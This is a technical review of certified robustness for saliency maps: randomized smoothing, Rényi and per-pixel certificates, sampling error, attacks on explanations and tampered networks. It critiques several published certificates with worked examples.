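Laplace noise is often worse than Gaussian noise even against ℓ1 attacks. For the four-pixel map with an ε_robust of 0.0102 nats, Laplace noise certifies ℓ1 changes of up to 0.10σ, compared with 0.14σ for Gaussian noise. In the limit as α approaches 1, Laplace noise gives the larger radius only if ε_robust is above about 1.6 nats. Yang and colleagues find that the best noise for a given norm has level sets shaped like the norm's Wulff crystal. For ℓ1 this is a cube, but the level sets of Laplace noise are diamonds.

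For ℓp norms with p > 2, the defender must use the Gaussian certificate and divide its radius by n^(1/2 − 1/p). For a 224×224 colour image, the divisor is 19.7 for ℓ4 and 388 for ℓ∞. The later certificate for single pixels by Anani and colleagues covers only changes of limited ℓ2 size.

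## Finite samples and the attacks used in tests

The Rényi certificates compare the smoothed maps of an image before and after an attack, but a user sees only sampled maps. Two sampled maps of the same image differ even without an attack. Levine and colleagues build sampling error into their certificate, at least for the original image. Liu and colleagues cover sampling error in a separate theorem.

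### Estimating the vote shares

The certified radius depends on the true vote shares, but the defender has only the sampled ones. In the four-pixel example with binary votes, the guarantee for the top two pixels depends on the gap between shares of 0.3 and 0.2. With 50 copies, Hoeffding's inequality puts all four sampled shares within 0.113 of the true ones, with 95% confidence. The second and third pixels might then be tied, so the defender can certify nothing. Ruling out a tie takes about 250 copies. With 1,000 copies, the error bound falls to 0.025. The true shares could then be as close as 0.275 and 0.225, which reduces the certified radius from 0.14σ to 0.07σ.

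Ignoring sampling error makes a map look more robust than it is. Suppose the noise is so strong that every pixel of a large image has an even chance of reaching the top half in each copy. The smoothed map is then flat, and its top half has no certificate. In a map from 50 copies, however, the scores vary by chance, mostly between 0.36 and 0.64. A defender who puts these scores into the published formula would certify that at least half of the pixels in the top half will stay there for changes of up to 0.04σ.

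### The sampling theorem

The theorem by Liu and colleagues concerns ε_robust, the smallest divergence that breaks the top-k guarantee. According to the informal version, the true ε_robust is unlikely to be much smaller than the value estimated from the sample, and the risk becomes negligible as T grows. This is the right kind of statement, but the formal version in the appendix reverses the inequality. It gives an upper limit on the probability that the estimate is safe, when a guarantee needs a lower limit.

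Reversing the sign does not repair the theorem. The proof assumes that every sampled share is within some error of the true share, then bounds the resulting change in N, the total whose negative logarithm is ε_robust, by multiplying the error by the sum of N's sensitivities to the individual shares. Some sensitivities are positive and others negative, so they partly cancel in the sum, but the errors' effects on N need not cancel. In the four-pixel example, suppose the sampled shares of the middle two pixels are 0.30 and 0.20 and the true shares are 0.29 and 0.21. N then rises by 0.0037, nine times the 0.0004 that the preprint's inequality allows. Summing the absolute values of the sensitivities would fix this step.

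The final formula also multiplies by this sum when it should divide by it. As printed, it gives a higher confidence level to certificates that are more sensitive to sampling error.

### Whether the published curves include sampling error

Liu and colleagues plot theoretical curves next to their measurements, which use T = 50. Their formulas for the certified radius apply only to the smoothed map, and the researchers state no confidence level for the curves. They presumably treated the sampled shares as exact.

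If the preprint had correctly allowed for sampling error, it would have had little to plot. The Hoeffding calculation for Sparsified SmoothGrad applies here too. With 50 copies and a map of 224×224 pixels, the defender could tell which of two shares was larger only if they differed by at least 76% of the range between the highest and lowest votes. With the graded votes described earlier and a k* of 2,500, the shares in 1,250th and 3,750th place would differ by only 11% of that range, even if every copy ranked the pixels in the same order. Separating them with Hoeffding's inequality would take about 2,300 copies. Sharper inequalities exist for votes that hardly vary between copies, but the preprint does not use one.

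### The tests on VOC2007

Liu and colleagues ran their experiments on the VOC2007 photographs with VGG-16, an image classifier with 16 layers of weights. The base map was the plain gradient. The noise had a shape parameter of 10 and, unless stated otherwise, σ = 0.1. The attacker could change each input value by up to 8/256 and took 300 steps to lower the total score of the top 2,500 pixels.

The table combines their results for different noise levels and attack sizes, ordered by the ratio of the two. The last column shows the overlap they claim their ℓ∞ formula guarantees. The formula is invalid for changes spread over many pixels, so these values are not certificates.

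| Noise level σ | Attack size | Attack size / σ | Measured overlap | Claimed minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 8/256 | 0.10 | 0.748 | 0.729 |
| 0.20 | 8/256 | 0.16 | 0.745 | 0.707 |
| 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.674 | 0.672 |
| 0.15 | 8/256 | 0.21 | 0.720 | 0.652 |
| 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.30 | 0.656 | 0.508 |
| 0.10 | 8/256 | 0.31 | 0.665 | 0.480 |
| 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.40 | 0.628 | 0.271 |
| 0.07 | 8/256 | 0.45 | 0.535 | 0.169 |

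The measured overlap is above the claimed minimum in every row, but this only weakly supports the claim. The measurements compare sampled maps after one particular attack, whereas the claim is about smoothed maps under the worst possible attack. At an attack size of 0.02 the margin is only 0.002, so a slightly better attack could have pushed the overlap below the claimed minimum.

Doubling the attack size from 0.02 to 0.04 lowered the measured overlap by less than five points. Extending a straight line through the three round attack sizes at σ = 0.1 gives an overlap of only about 0.72 at size zero. This rough extrapolation suggests that much of the lost overlap comes from sampling rather than the attack. Mapping each unattacked photograph twice with fresh noise and measuring the overlap would check this, but the preprint reports no such test. It also doesn't report the number of test images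 or error ranges for these figures. The overlap is slightly higher at 8/256 than at 0.03, although the attack is larger, so differences of about a point probably mean nothing.

### Fewer copies and computing cost

With 50 copies, Liu and colleagues found that Rényi-Robust-Smooth kept about 10% more overlap than Sparsified SmoothGrad over a range of k. The abstract of the journal version by Liu and colleagues puts the gain at about 12%. They also compared the two methods with fewer copies:

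| Copies T | Rényi-Robust-Smooth | Sparsified SmoothGrad | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50.84% | 22.10% | 28.7 |
| 10 | 58.02% | 41.90% | 16.1 |
| 15 | 60.80% | 47.67% | 13.1 |
| 20 | 63.60% | 53.93% | 9.7 |
| 25 | 64.48% | 54.99% | 9.5 |
| 30 | 65.67% | 56.99% | 8.7 |

The abstract's claim that the new method is twice as robust when computing power is scarce is based on the row for five copies. Tied scores could explain much of the difference in that row. Suppose 5,000 pixels tie for first place and the program picks 2,500 of them at random. Two such picks from the same map would share half their pixels on average, even without an attack. The formal definition of overlap in the preprint by Liu and colleagues leaves out every pixel in a tie that crosses the cut-off, so this map would have an overlap of zero with itself. Liu and colleagues tested the accuracy of a version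 of Sparsified SmoothGrad with a better tie-breaking rule, but they did not include that version in the robustness table.

The number of copies is a fair measure of computing time, because each copy needs a forward and a backward pass through the network, and these passes take up almost all the running time of both methods. According to Liu and colleagues, earlier certified methods could take hours to produce one map for a large image or a complex network. At two copies a second, the 8,192 copies that Levine and colleagues used would take 68 minutes, while 50 copies would take 25 seconds. But most of this saving comes from leaving out the sampling error. The 2,300 copies in the earlier calculation would take 19 minutes.

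### An attack on a different map

The most important limit of these tests is that they used a transfer attack. Liu and colleagues searched for changes that disrupt the plain gradient map, then tested both defences on the same altered photographs. The results show only how well the defences work against an attacker who does not know about them.

The toy network from the first section shows why such an attack can be weak. Once changes of 0.01 have swapped the scores of *a* and *b* in the base map, further changes in the same direction don't affect that map, so an attacker who looks only at it has no reason to continue. The smoothed scores are then still nearly equal, at 1.94 and 2.06. An attacker who targeted the smoothed map would change pixels by the full 0.03 allowed and push the smoothed scores to 1.72 and 2.28.

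The attack also seems to change most values by less than the limit permits. Ghorbani and colleagues trim only the values that exceed the limit, but the algorithm printed by Liu and colleagues shrinks the whole change until its largest value fits. If the search proposes changes of 4, 1 and 0.5 times the limit, trimming gives 1, 1 and 0.5, while shrinking gives 1, 0.25 and 0.125. If the proposed changes to a photograph with 150,528 values followed a bell curve, the largest would be about 4.5 times the typical one, so the typical value would change by less than two brightness steps out of the permitted eight. If the experiments followed the printed algorithm, they tested a much weaker attack than the stated size suggests.

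### Attacking the defence itself

An adaptive attack is designed with the defence in mind. Here, the attacker would try to lower the smoothed scores of the pixels that rank highest in the defended map. The attacker cannot know which noise the defender will draw, so each step of the search has to average over many noisy copies. With 50 copies per step and 300 steps, attacking one photograph requires 15,000 noisy maps instead of 300 plain ones.

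The ranking poses a second problem. A pixel's rank is one plus the number of pixels with a larger gradient. Most tiny changes to the image don't change this rank, so its derivative can't guide the attacker's search. The attacker can replace each yes-or-no comparison between two gradients with a smooth curve from 0 to 1. The search then uses these approximate ranks, and the final test uses the real ones. Levine and colleagues similarly attacked a relaxed version of their own votes.

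Within its radius, a valid certificate holds even against attackers who know everything about the defence, so tests with adaptive attacks would not be needed as evidence of safety. The attacks tested on VOC2007, however, were far outside the range of any valid certificate. The standard attack was 22 times as large as 0.0014, the largest radius that Gaussian noise could certify for the graded votes. At that size, a test with an adaptive attack would give the best available evidence of robustness, but the preprint reports none.

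### Independent comparisons

Other researchers have confirmed that averaging over noise helps against attacks. *Smoothed Geometry for Robust Attribution* (2020) compared several kinds of map on networks with ordinary training, using top-k overlap among other measures. SmoothGrad and a version with uniform noise were more robust than plain and integrated gradients on most measures, especially on ImageNet. Of the two, SmoothGrad did better on datasets with small images, and the uniform-noise version did better on those with large images. Neither method uses votes, so averaging alone probably accounts for some of the robustness of the voting methods.

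Zhang and Farnia, in *MoreauGrad* (2023), tested Sparsified SmoothGrad against a method that replaces random noise with a search. MoreauGrad looks for a nearby image x̃ that minimises

class score(x̃) + ‖x̃ − x‖²/(2ρ),

where ρ sets how far the search may stray from the original image x. The map is (x − x̃)/ρ, so it highlights the pixels that the search changed most. If the class score does not curve downwards too sharply, a change of ℓ2 size ε can move this map by at most a fixed multiple of ε. The bound limits the distance between two maps and does not directly protect the ranking of their pixels.

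Zhang and Farnia compared MoreauGrad with other methods, including SmoothGrad and Sparsified SmoothGrad, on CIFAR-10, Tiny-ImageNet and ImageNet, using the ℓ2 attack of Levine and colleagues. They report that MoreauGrad did better than the others on top-k overlap, distance between maps and a measure of visual similarity. They designed MoreauGrad themselves, and they do not explain in the main text whether they aimed the attack at each method's own map. They did not test Rényi-Robust-Smooth, so the comparison is not evidence for or against its advantage over Sparsified SmoothGrad.

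Later papers on certificates disagree about what the earlier work achieved. In 2024, *Certified ℓ2 Attribution Robustness via Uniformly Smoothed Attributions* claimed that no existing work offered valid certificates for saliency maps through randomized smoothing. A year later, Anani and colleagues listed both earlier methods and described the Rényi bound as the tighter one.

Anani and colleagues avoid much of the sampling problem by certifying each pixel separately. Their method, like Sparsified SmoothGrad, marks the top K% of pixels as important and the rest as unimportant for each noisy copy. It certifies a pixel only if sampling shows, at a chosen confidence level, that one of the two marks has probability above a threshold τ, and otherwise abstains. The certified radius is σΦ⁻¹(τ), or 0.67σ for τ = 0.75.

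Fifty copies can be enough for a pixel that gets the same mark in every copy. If the true probability of that mark were 0.75 or less, this would happen less than once in 1.7 million trials. That is rare enough to give 95% confidence for all the pixels of a 224×224 map at once, provided the defender uses separate copies to choose which mark to test. If even one of the 50 copies gave a different mark, the method would have to abstain at this threshold.

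## What the guarantee covers and what it is silent on

With the corrections from the previous sections in place, the guarantee fits into one sentence:

The guarantee covers every image within ℓ2 distance L of the given image, for the same network and the same class. With probability at least 95% over the defender's noise, the smoothed maps of all these images each share at least a fraction β of their top k pixels with the given image's smoothed map.

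The remaining 5% is the risk that the scores estimated from the defender's sample are too inaccurate for the guarantee to hold, and it does not grow with the number of attacks. Levine and colleagues prove a version that uses the given image's sampled map instead of its smoothed map. A guarantee for two sampled maps would have to allow for sampling error in both. With 8,192 copies, two scores would have to differ by at least 0.12 instead of 0.06, even for a tiny attack, and the confidence would fall to 90%.

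A doctor usually receives a single photograph, which may already have been attacked, and has no original to compare it with. Because distance is symmetric, a certificate for the received photograph also covers the original if the attacker changed it by no more than L. But the attacker can choose a change that shrinks the certificate. In the toy network, lowering *a* and raising *b* by 0.005 each reduces the certified radius for their order from 0.0071 to zero. The doctor would then know that the order is uncertain, but not which pixel came first in the original.

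### A map that ignores the network

The proof doesn't depend on what the network does. Levine and colleagues note that their theorem holds for any function with scores between 0 and 1, so it also holds for the program from the first section that always highlights the centre of the image. Suppose it highlights 2,500 pixels. Each gets a vote of 1 in every noisy copy, so with exact scores the Gaussian rule certifies the whole map against changes of any size. The Rényi proof certifies only that at least half of these pixels stay highlighted for changes up to 1.18σ, and that all of them do for changes up to 0.028σ, although no change to the image could remove any of them.

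Anani and colleagues found nearly constant maps in real networks. When they computed the plain gradient at the last layer of an image classifier instead of at its input, the map was almost the same grid pattern every time. A very high share of the pixels in these maps was certified, but the maps were no more useful than chance for locating the right photograph in a grid of four.

### A change that flips the label

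Liu and colleagues define robustness for a fixed class and assume that the attack does not change the predicted label. Limiting the size of the change to the image does not guarantee this. Suppose the toy network has a second class, "dog", with the score 2.58*c*. On the original image, "cat" scores 2.330 and "dog" scores 2.322, so the network predicts "cat". Raising *c* by 0.005 changes the scores to 2.3325 for "cat" and 2.3349 for "dog", so the prediction becomes "dog".

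If each noisy copy votes only for its top pixel, *a* leads the smoothed map for "cat", and its lead is certified for changes up to 0.0071. The certificate is correct because *a* still leads that map after the change. But software that explains the winning class now shows the map for "dog", where only *c* matters.

A defender can close this gap by certifying the label too. The network already processes every noisy copy, so the defender can take a majority vote over its labels for those copies. Both the map and the label are then certified within the smaller of their two radii. The defender has to report the majority label, which is wrong more often than the network's label for the clean image. For photographs, the map's radius would probably be the smaller one, because certified radii for labels are much larger.

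An attacker may also want to change the label while keeping the explanation the same, to avoid suspicion. A certificate that the map is stable does not protect against this. *EnsembleSHAP* (Wang and Jia, 2026) addresses this attack for classifiers that vote over many random subsets of the features. It reuses the votes to score each feature, which takes little extra computation, and guarantees that the highest-ranked features include features the attacker changed. Wang and Jia believe this is the first proof against such "explanation-preserving" attacks.

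### Changes that the overlap does not count

Top-k overlap ignores order, as Liu and colleagues note in a footnote. In the four-pixel example with graded votes, the exact rule certifies that W and X both stay in the top two for changes up to 0.34σ. It certifies that W stays ahead of X only up to 0.10σ, which is the radius that matters to a doctor who looks at the brightest spot first.

The overlap also doesn't measure where the replacements appear. Suppose a certificate guarantees two-thirds of the top 2,500 pixels. The other 833 can be anywhere, and they could fill a 28×28 square in a part of the photograph that the original map left dark. A viewer might well read that square as a second finding. In a photograph of a skin lesion, it could draw attention to healthy skin while the map still met its guarantee.

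### The network's behaviour close to the image

The guarantee covers only the smoothed map. It does not protect the base map, even if the software displaying that map also computes the certificate in the background. It also does not limit how much the two maps can differ.

The base map and the smoothed map can differ a lot because the noisy copies lie far from the image. With σ = 0.1, practically every noisy copy of a 224×224 colour image lies at an ℓ2 distance of about 0.1 × 388, or 39, from the original. A change of size 0.03 is about 1,300 times smaller. If the network relies on different pixels in a small region around the attacked image, the base map will show this but the smoothed map will not, because no copy falls in that region. An attack that changes only the base map may therefore have changed which pixels the network relies on at that image, and a certificate for the smoothed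 map cannot rule this out.

### A tampered network

The proof compares one network's maps for two images, so it does not cover changes to the network itself. Anani and colleagues list manipulation of the model as a separate kind of attack, alongside backdoors and poisoned training data.

In *Fooling Neural Network Interpretations via Adversarial Model Manipulation* (2019), Heo, Joo and Moon retrain a network so that its saliency maps mislead people, while barely reducing its accuracy. No certificate for changes to the image covers this attack, which changes the network instead. Liu and colleagues nonetheless cite the paper as evidence that small changes to an image can distort its map.

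In the toy network, the attacker only has to add 10*c* to the score of every class. This leaves the differences between the scores unchanged, so every image keeps its label and its class probabilities. But the map for "cat" changes from (3, 1, 0.5, 1.5) to (3, 1, 10.5, 1.5). Pixel *c* now ranks first in every noisy copy, and the exact rule certifies its lead against changes of any size, so the tampered network has a better certificate than the original. This particular change would not affect a map of the class probability, which depends only on differences between scores.

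*Prediction certification cannot replace explanation certification* (2026) presents a theorem about a reliable model and a compromised one that match in accuracy, calibration and every other certificate for their predictions. But they differ in accuracy once in use, and in a certificate for their explanations. That certificate puts a lower limit on faithfulness and an upper limit on instability. Both limits come from conformal prediction, which derives error limits from a set of test cases. They hold only if new cases resemble the test cases or differ from them by a bounded amount. Smoothing needs no such assumption, but it certifies only stability, so the tampered toy network passes.

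### Just outside the radius

The map may change just beyond the certified radius, or it may never change. In the toy network, *a* and *b* swap places as soon as an input change in the worst direction exceeds 0.0071. The map that ignores the network never changes, even though its Rényi radius is finite.

A weaker guarantee often still holds where a stronger one ends. Take the earlier example of eight pixels with scores 0.90, 0.80, 0.70, 0.50, 0.45, 0.30, 0.20 and 0.15. With exact scores, the test of Levine and colleagues guarantees the following for the top four:

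| Size of the change | Pixels certain to stay in the top four |
|---|---|
| Up to 0.33σ | 3 |
| Up to 0.68σ | 2 |
| Up to 1.06σ | 1 |
| Larger | 0 |

A radius for only one β doesn't show these steps. Reporting the whole list takes almost no extra computation, since all the values come from the same scores.

### Three labels for every pixel

Anani and colleagues published their certificate for single pixels at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2025. They argue that an overlap for the whole image is too coarse because it does not show which pixels a viewer can rely on. Their method treats the map as a segmentation and assigns each pixel a class. It marks the top K% of pixels in each noisy copy as important and the rest as unimportant. A pixel's final label is the mark whose probability is above τ, or "undecided" if neither mark qualifies. At their default settings of σ = 0.15 and τ =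 0.75, the certified radius σΦ⁻¹(τ) is 0.15 × 0.674 ≈ 0.10.

They use 100 copies and allow an error probability of 0.1%. If that risk is divided evenly among the 50,176 pixels of a 224×224 map, a pixel needs the same mark in at least 96 copies. A pixel that ranks in the top K% in 90 copies would have a high score in Sparsified SmoothGrad, but here it counts as undecided.

With τ = 0.95, the share of certified pixels fell to zero for every method because 100 copies were too few. A mark with a probability of only 95% would still appear in all 100 copies 0.6% of the time, which is above the permitted error. A defender would need about 346 unanimous copies to certify a pixel at that threshold. With 100 copies, even a map that never changes could get a radius of only about 0.15.

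Anani and colleagues use a theorem from work on segmentation, which states that a certified pixel keeps its label under every change smaller than the radius. This is slightly too strong, because the probability of the mark may have fallen from τ to one half at the edge of the radius, so the pixel may become undecided.

In the toy network, suppose *a* is 0.60, *b* is 0.50, and only the top pixel is marked as important. With σ = 0.1, *a* is important in 76% of noisy copies, and its radius at τ = 0.75 is 0.067. If an attacker lowers *a* by 0.047 and raises *b* by the same amount, a change with an ℓ2 size of 0.066, *a* is important in only 52% of copies and the method no longer labels it. An attacker who stays within the radius can therefore reduce the share of certified pixels, but the proof guarantees that they cannot switch a certified label from important to unimportant, or the reverse.

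### How many pixels get a certificate

Anani and colleagues tested 12 methods for computing saliency maps on 100 ImageNet photographs and five classifiers. Four were convolutional networks (ResNet-18, Wide ResNet-50-2, ResNet-152 and VGG-11), and the fifth was ViT-B/16, a transformer that processes the image as a sequence of patches. They computed each map both at the input and at the last layer that still has a spatial layout, where the map is a coarse grid enlarged to the size of the image.

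The table shows the pattern for ResNet-18. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) passes the class score backwards through the network and divides it among the inputs of each layer. CAM methods weight the last layer's feature maps by their importance for the class. RISE hides random parts of the image and records how the class score changes, and occlusion does the same with a sliding mask.

| Method | Share of certified pixels at the input | Share at the last layer |
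|---|---|---|
| RISE | Highest | High |
| LRP | Second highest | Higher than at the input |
| Gradient, guided backpropagation | Close to zero | Highest, but nearly constant maps |
| Integrated gradients, input × gradient | Close to zero | Below the CAM family at larger radii |
| CAM and four variants | Low | High, especially Grad-CAM++ and Layer-CAM |
| Occlusion | Low | High |

The plain gradient at the input, the base map in both overlap certificates, has almost no pixels with a stable label at a radius of 0.10. The same map may still have an overlap certificate, because that certificate allows many pixels to leave the top k and does not require a near-unanimous vote on any pixel. But a user of such a map cannot rely on any particular pixel.

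RISE does well partly because each of its maps is already an average over 6,000 random masks. The masks are large and soft-edged, so neighbouring pixels get similar scores. Certification requires averaging again over 100 noisy copies of the photograph, which takes 600,000 passes through the network.

Higher noise levels raised the radius to 0.17 and 0.22 but lowered the certified share for most methods. On the transformer, gradient methods again certified few pixels, and the CAM family did worse than on convolutional networks. RISE still certified a high share. Anani and colleagues did not test CAM or LRP on the transformer, because neither extends to it easily.

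The certified share counts unimportant pixels as well as important ones. When K is 10%, 90% of the pixels in every copy are unimportant, so a map can have a high certified share without having any pixels certified as important. In an extreme case, from the tests on grids of photographs with K set to 50%, the method certified every pixel in the last-layer gradient's map as unimportant. This should be impossible if half of the pixels are important in every copy. Presumably many pixels had identical scores, and the program marked all those tied at the cut-off as unimportant.

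### Revealing more of the image

In *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions*, Jin, Xue and colleagues (2025) certify the network's prediction instead of the map. They treat an explanation as a set of visible features, with the rest of the input blanked out. A photograph is divided into 196 features, each a patch of 16×16 pixels, and the explanation is the 49 patches with the highest scores. If these patches justify the prediction, revealing a few more should not change it.

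Revealing more of an image sometimes changes the network's classification. LIME is a method that fits a simple model to the network's answers for partly hidden inputs. In one example, a transformer classified the patches LIME selected as a loggerhead sea turtle. After Jin and colleagues revealed three more patches, the transformer's answer changed to "coral reef".

An explanation has hard stability at radius r if revealing up to r more features never changes the prediction. Soft stability instead uses a stability rate, the share of the possible ways to reveal up to r more features that leave the prediction unchanged. Suppose an input has five features and the explanation shows two. There are seven ways to reveal up to two of the other three: one that adds nothing, three that add one feature and three that add two. If only one of the seven, a pair, changes the prediction, the stability rate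 at radius 2 is 6/7, or about 86%, while the explanation has hard stability only up to radius 1.

For real inputs, Jin and colleagues estimate the rate by sampling:

1. Draw the number of extra features, giving each number a probability in proportion to how many sets of that size exist.
2. Draw that many hidden features at random and reveal them.
3. Check whether the prediction is the same as for the original explanation.
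4. Repeat N times and compute the share of unchanged predictions.

By Hoeffding's inequality, the estimate is within ε of the true rate with probability at least 1 − δ if the number of samples N is at least ln(2/δ)/(2ε²). For an error of 0.1 and 90% confidence, 150 samples are enough. This number does not depend on image size, because the method estimates one quantity instead of a score for every pixel.

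Jin and colleagues also offer a certificate for hard stability. If all N samples leave the prediction unchanged, and N is at least ln δ/ln(1 − ε), then with confidence 1 − δ, at most a share ε of the possible sets changes the prediction. With ε = 1% and 95% confidence, 299 samples are enough. But this is weaker than hard stability as they define it because, like soft stability, it describes typical additions rather than the worst one. With 147 hidden patches, there are 529,544 ways to reveal up to three, so a 1% failure rate allows about 5,300 sets that change the prediction, any one of which an attacker could use.

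MuS, an earlier method than the sampling method, certifies hard stability for a smoothed classifier. It averages the classifier's answers over many versions of the input in which each feature stays visible with probability λ. Its guarantees end at a radius of 1/(2λ), so even with λ = 0.25 they cover at most two extra features. The sampling method gave useful certificates at much larger radii without any smoothing. Light smoothing can raise the stability rate further.

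Jin and colleagues tested explanation methods on 2,000 ImageNet photographs and 10,653 tweets. For the photographs, LIME and SHAP (which credits each feature with its average contribution to the prediction) had higher stability rates than two gradient-based methods, and all four had higher rates than a random choice of patches. For the tweets, which the language model RoBERTa classified, the methods' stability rates were hard to distinguish.

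Soft stability can hold for an uninformative explanation, just as robustness can hold for a map that ignores the network. The definition compares the prediction for the enlarged explanation with the prediction for the original explanation, not for the whole image. If a network classifies a nearly blank photograph as "coral reef", and revealing a few more patches does not change the prediction, the blank explanation is stable. A user therefore also has to check that the visible features alone produce the label being explained.

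### The similarity of whole maps

*Certified ℓ2 Attribution Robustness via Uniformly Smoothed Attributions*, by Wang and Kong, replaces top-k overlap with the cosine of the angle between the two smoothed maps. The noise is drawn uniformly from an ℓ2 ball of radius r centered on the image. If an attacker moves the image by ε, the ball moves with it. The old and new balls overlap if ε is less than 2r, and the maps computed in the overlap contribute equally to both averages.

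Let V be the volume that belongs to only one of the two balls, divided by the volume of one ball. It runs from 0 if the balls coincide to 2 if they do not touch. If no single map is longer than M, the smoothed map h can move by at most MV. Wang and Kong conclude that the cosine cannot fall below

‖h‖/√(‖h‖² + M²V²).

This is the cosine after h has moved by MV at a right angle to itself. A movement of the same length that also points slightly backwards turns the map further, and if MV is larger than ‖h‖, a movement straight backwards reverses the map completely. The correct limit is √(1 − M²V²/‖h‖²) if MV is smaller than ‖h‖; otherwise, this argument gives no limit.

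The two-piece network from the section on noise shapes confirms that the published formula is wrong. Its saliency map highlights the top half of the image if the mean brightness is below a threshold and the bottom half if it is above. In this example, a 224×224 colour image has a mean brightness 0.00064 below the threshold, and the noise is drawn from a ball of radius 3.5. The noise nearly cancels out in the mean, so practically no noisy copy crosses the threshold. An attacker then brightens every value by 0.0013, a third of a brightness step. This is an ℓ2 change of 0.5, and it puts practically all noisy copies above the threshold. The smoothed maps before and after the attack highlight opposite halves, so their cosine is zero, although the published formula guarantees at least 0.45.

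The error also affects the reported results. The published formula gives a value of 0.71 or less exactly when MV is at least as large as ‖h‖. Wang and Kong report limits between 0.30 and 0.64 for MNIST and between 0.17 and 0.30 for ImageNet, all below 0.71, so the correct formula guarantees nothing for a typical image in these tests. They attacked 200,000 MNIST images for each setting and found no cosine below their limit, which suggests that the maps were fairly stable but cannot replace the proof.

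A larger ball could in principle make the certificate meaningful. Since h cannot be longer than M, V must be below 1, so the balls must share more than half their volume. For an attack of size 0.5 on a 224×224 colour image, that requires a radius of about 144, which means noise of about 0.37 at each value on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white). At the largest radius tested, 3.5, the noise was 0.009 and the two balls had practically no volume in common.

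In the same work, Wang and Kong attacked the smoothed map itself on CIFAR-10, so their results are evidence about smoothing that does not depend on a theorem. For a network with ordinary training, smoothing raised the top-k overlap from 34% to 39% for gradient maps and from 47% to 53% for integrated gradients. These gains are small compared with the effect of training. A network trained to keep its maps stable reached 84% without smoothing, and smoothing added at most one point. For two other specially trained networks, smoothing lowered the overlap by three or four points.

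### Certificates for other kinds of explanation

Two papers from 2026 extend the idea from saliency maps to the inner parts of a network. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* deals with attention weights, which determine how much a transformer draws on each token, such as a word, in its input. It certifies that the same k tokens keep the highest weights for every input in a small neighbourhood. A stronger version also certifies their order.

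Instead of sampling noise, the method propagates limits for each weight through the network, then uses the fact that the weights add up to 1. Suppose the first of three weights lies between 0.45 and 0.60, the second between 0.20 and 0.50, and the third between 0.20 and 0.30. The first two ranges overlap, so they don't show which weight is larger. But if the second weight were as large as the first, both would be at least 0.45, and adding the third would bring the total to at least 1.10, which is more than 1. The first weight must therefore be the largest.

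For the first layer of a small model, the resulting certificates matched what random sampling and a search for attacks found at all six sizes of change tested. Computing such tight limits requires access to the network's weights, which smoothing does not need.

*Certified Circuits* (2026) applies smoothing to the search for circuits, which are the parts of a network that carry out a particular task. Researchers usually find a circuit by scoring each part on a set of examples and keeping the highest-scoring ones, so a different set may produce a different circuit. The smoothed search repeats this on randomly edited versions of the set. It certifies individual decisions to keep or drop a part against a limited number of edits, made by an attacker or by chance, to the set of examples rather than to a single image.

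The table compares these certificates. The first four concern only a map and its scores, so a map that does not depend on the network passes all of them.

| Certificate | What stays the same | Permitted change | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Levine and colleagues | A share of the top k pixels | ℓ2 change to the image | Scores between 0 and 1, enough noisy copies |
| Liu and colleagues | A share of the top k pixels | ℓ2 change to the image, other norms by conversion | Accurate vote shares, corrected formulas |
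| Anani and colleagues | The more frequent mark of each certified pixel | ℓ2 change to the image | Nearly unanimous noisy copies |
| Wang and Kong | The direction of the whole map | ℓ2 change to the image | Maps of limited length, corrected formula |
| Jin and colleagues | The prediction, at a stated rate | Up to r more visible features | Random additions, no attacker |
| Wang and Jia | The top features' ability to expose changed ones | An attack that flips the label | A classifier that votes over random subsets of features |
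| *Prediction certification cannot replace explanation certification* | Minimum faithfulness and maximum instability | A range of operating conditions | New cases similar to the test cases |
| *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* | The k tokens with the most attention | A small neighbourhood of the input | Access to the network's weights |
| *Certified Circuits* | Individual parts of a circuit | A limited number of edits to the example set | Random edits by the defender |

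## What smoothing costs in faithfulness when there is no attack

Most images that a classifier processes have not been attacked. For those images, the defence doesn't benefit the user, who still sees the smoothed map instead of the base map. How much faithfulness the user loses depends on how well the smoothed map describes the network compared with the base map.

### The function behind the average

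SmoothGrad averages signed gradients, and the result is the exact gradient of a different function. Let F(x) be the noise-averaged class score, meaning the expected value of f(x + δ) over all possible noise δ. A small step in x moves every noisy copy by the same step, so the slope of the average is the average of the slopes:

∇F(x) = E[∇f(x + δ)].

SmoothGrad's smoothed map is therefore the plain gradient map of a model that adds noise to its input and averages the scores.

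The ReLU unit f(x) = max(0, x − 1) is off at x = 0.9, so its derivative there is 0. With σ = 0.5, 42% of noisy copies of x are above 1, where the derivative is 1, so the smoothed derivative is 0.42.

The value 0.42 is wrong for this input, because no change smaller than 0.1 affects the output. It is a fair description of the neighbourhood, though. Within one standard deviation of the input, from x = 0.4 to x = 1.4, the output rises from 0 to 0.4, an average slope of 0.4. A doctor who asks why the network gave this photograph its label wants an answer about that photograph, while a developer who wants to know what the network responds to in similar photographs may prefer an answer about the neighbourhood.

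The noise level sets the size of the neighbourhood. The last column of the table gives the largest change in the derivative that an attacker could cause by moving x by 0.01 from any starting point.

| Noise level σ | Derivative at x = 0.9 | Largest change from a step of 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| No noise | 0 | 1 |
| 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.080 |
| 0.1 | 0.16 | 0.040 |
| 0.5 | 0.42 | 0.008 |
| 1 | 0.46 | 0.004 |

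More noise makes the map more stable but moves it further from the true derivative. Some tradeoff is unavoidable, because a smoothed map that equalled the base map at every image would be exactly as fragile. With a quadratic score, for example, the gradient changes at a constant rate, so averaging leaves it unchanged and gives no protection.

Tan and Tian (2023), in *Robust Explanation for Free or At the Cost of Faithfulness*, prove that SmoothGrad trades off faithfulness against robustness. They also show that an explanation's robustness depends on the model's, so a robust model gets robust explanations without this trade-off.

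### Scores and labels

The average gradient over noisy copies equals the gradient of the average score only if the score has no jumps, and a label jumps. Suppose the output is 1 if x is above 1 and 0 otherwise. The derivative is zero in practically every noisy copy, so the averaged map is zero. But at x = 0.9, with noise of σ = 0.5, the probability that the output is 1 rises with x at a slope of 0.78.

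This matters to a defender who certifies the label by a majority vote over noisy copies, because averaged gradients of the class score do not explain that vote. The defender could instead multiply each copy's noise by the model's output on that copy, average the products and divide by σ². This gives the correct slope of 0.78 in this example, but for a large image it needs many more copies.

A more common mismatch arises when the software predicts with the plain network but displays a smoothed map, so the map explains a different model from the one making the predictions. Jin and colleagues raise the same objection to certificates based on randomly hiding features, which hold for the smoothed classifier but not the original.

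### What absolute values and votes measure

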